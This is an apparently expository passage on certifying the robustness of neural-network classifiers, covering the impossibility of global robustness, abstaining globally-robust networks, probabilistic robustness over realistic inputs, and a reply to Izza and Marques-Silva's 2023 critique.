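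The margin replaces the choice of ε with a choice of σ. Kielhöfer and colleagues consider σ easier to choose because engineers already set acceptable failure rates for other products. But changing σ can still reverse the ranking of two models. With σ = 0.05, model A has a margin of 0.02 and model B has 0.04, while with σ = 0.5, A has 0.09 and B still has 0.04. The margin also ignores misclassified inputs, so it is infinite for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Readers therefore need to consider ordinary accuracy as well.

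### Why robustness at every input is impossible

The simplest definition of global robustness applies the local condition to every input:

> for every x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, h(x) = h(x′).

No classifier that uses at least two classes can satisfy this definition on a connected input space, however small ε is. For images whose pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, this can be proved using only a straight line between two images that the classifier puts in different classes.

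Suppose the classifier labels image a "cat" and image b "dog". The image halfway between them has a different class from at least one of the two. Keep the half of the line whose ends have different classes, and divide it again. After n divisions, the ends are ‖a − b‖/2ⁿ apart and still have different classes. The segments close in on a single image z, and every ball around z contains images of different classes. The robustness radius at z is therefore zero. ∎

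Pixels in a digital image take a finite number of values, so the argument changes slightly. Changing one pixel at a time by one grey level eventually turns a into b. The class must switch at some step, so global robustness fails for any ε of at least 1/255 in L1, L2 or L∞. At a smaller ε, the condition holds only because no other digital image is within ε.

A limit on how much the scores may change can hold at every input, because scores can vary gradually. The predicted class can still switch at the boundary between classes.

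### Abstaining between the classes

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a version of global robustness for classifiers that can abstain, written ⊥. For any two inputs within distance ε of each other, the classifier must give both the same class or abstain on at least one. The threshold classifier satisfies this for ε = 0.1 if it abstains on inputs from 0.65 to 0.75, because any input it labels "low" is then more than 0.1 away from any input it labels "high".

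To build such a network, they add an extra score for abstaining. Let j be the class with the highest score, and let K_i be a proven limit on how much the score of class i can change per unit of distance. The extra score is

> f_⊥(x) = the largest value of f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all classes i ≠ j.

The extra score is a rival's score plus the most that the rival's score can rise and the most that the leader's can fall within distance ε of the input. Suppose the leading score is 5, the only rival has 3, and each score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. At ε = 0.1, the extra score is 3 + 0.1 × (4 + 4) = 3.8, which is below 5, so the network answers. At ε = 0.3, it is 5.4, which is above 5, so the network abstains. Whenever the network answers, the original classifier is locally robust within ε of that input.

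Using ε/2 in the formula is enough for global robustness at distance ε. If two inputs are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. When the network answers on both inputs, each answer must match the original classifier's prediction at the midpoint, so the two answers agree.

A network that always abstains also meets the definition. Leino and colleagues prevent this by treating abstention (⊥) as a wrong answer during training, so the network learns to separate the scores enough to give an answer. They report a verified robust accuracy of 63% on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58. Leino and Fredrikson adapted this training method for their relaxed conditions.

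The limits K_i apply to the whole input space, so they can be larger than necessary around most real images if the scores change slowly there. However, Leino and colleagues proved that if local limits can certify every input in a finite set, there is a classifier that makes the same predictions on those inputs and certifies them all with one global limit. They acknowledge that training may not find this classifier.

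As with randomised smoothing, an attacker may still be able to make the network abstain. This is acceptable if a person can take over, but less so if the system has to act immediately.

### Restricting the inputs or the rate of failure

Another solution is to require robustness only at inputs drawn from the data distribution. Wang and colleagues take this approach because, they note, only a constant classifier has a minimum robustness radius everywhere. If the decision boundary runs mainly through images of static and blends of cats and dogs, few real images will be near it.

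This requires a way to describe the real inputs. Li and colleagues propose a probabilistic program, which generates new examples of a class through a series of random choices. For a handwritten digit, these might be the shapes and positions of the strokes. Li and colleagues reject the uniform distribution because it covers mostly meaningless images. Sampling from everything that the network classifies as "cat" doesn't work either, because this region can cross the true boundary between classes. A claim based on the program depends on which examples it generates. If it never generates a 7 with a crossbar, the result doesn't show how the network handles one.

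Li and colleagues then estimate the share of generated inputs at which robustness fails, with a stated error and confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 inputs are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, if the result at each input is correct.

As in probabilistic robustness, each input is allowed a small failure rate τ under random changes. The cumulative robustness curve shows, for each τ, the share of inputs whose failure rate is at most τ. If five inputs have failure rates of 0, 0, one in a million, one in a thousand and one in five, the curve is 40% at τ = 0 and rises to 60% at one in a million and 80% at one in a thousand.

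Ordinary sampling would rarely detect a failure rate of one in a million. Li and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which keeps the random changes that come closest to causing an error, generates new changes from them and repeats. If a tenth of the changes reach each new level and the sixth level is failure, the estimated rate is one in a million. Because this is too slow to run on every input, they use it to calibrate a faster estimate. Like other probabilistic claims, the result doesn't rule out an attack.

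### The 2023 critique of certified robustness

In 2023, two researchers used the impossibility of global robustness to challenge research on local robustness as well. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call the continuing efforts to deliver robust models misguided. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any classifier with at least two classes and real-valued inputs has some input at which an arbitrarily small change alters the prediction.
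2. To certify a classifier as robust, one must show that its prediction is constant around every input.
3. Evaluations check only selected inputs, usually from a dataset, so they can miss the inputs at which robustness fails.
4. Robustness therefore cannot be certified, and any result that declares a classifier robust is wrong.

Their example is a classifier with one feature, trained on five numbers. It labels 0, 0.3 and 0.4 as class 0, and 0.7 and 1 as class 1, with a boundary at about 0.6946. Checking only the training data would suggest that the classifier is robust for any ε below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. But it isn't robust at the boundary for any positive ε.

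Izza and Marques-Silva also tested 13 networks with binary weights or similarly simplified ones, eight for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. They used a solver on two copies of each network to search for two nearby inputs with different predicted classes. The solver found such a pair for every network in less than three minutes, even when only one feature could change. The search allowed any inputs, however, so the pairs need not resemble digits or photographs.

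Boundary inputs exist, but they don't make results at other inputs wrong. In the one-feature example, the classifier is locally robust at 0.3 with a radius of 0.1, because it assigns class 0 to every number from 0.2 to 0.4. Its failure at 0.6946 doesn't affect this. Similarly, a proof for one test image in the verification competition remains valid whatever the network does elsewhere. Such proofs don't show that the network is robust at every input, and Izza and Marques-Silva are right to object to that conclusion.

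Izza and Marques-Silva also define certification more strictly than their source, the 2019 paper on randomised smoothing by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Under that paper's definition, the prediction must be constant within "some set around" each input. Izza and Marques-Silva use the same ε for every input, but the original definition allows a smaller set for inputs near the boundary. Randomised smoothing works this way, with a certified radius that shrinks to zero as the vote approaches a tie. Only inputs on the boundary itself then have no positive radius.

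Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that only realistic inputs matter, and answer that a distribution estimated from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong and that unlikely inputs can still occur. Both points are serious objections to promises about future inputs. They also object that verifiers treat every input in the ball as possible, even unrealistic ones. This doesn't weaken a successful proof, because the proof only covers some additional inputs that will never occur.

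They suggest that future work could explicitly exclude some inputs, such as records with an impossible combination of facts. If this left a gap wider than ε between the classes, the impossibility proof would no longer apply, because a line from one class to the other would pass through excluded inputs.

The best reply to the critique is to check each untested input when it arrives. A network that abstains unless it can certify the input guarantees that every answer it gives is locally robust, without any assumption about the input distribution. Boundary inputs still exist, but the network abstains on them. Its usefulness depends on how often it abstains on the inputs people give it in practice.
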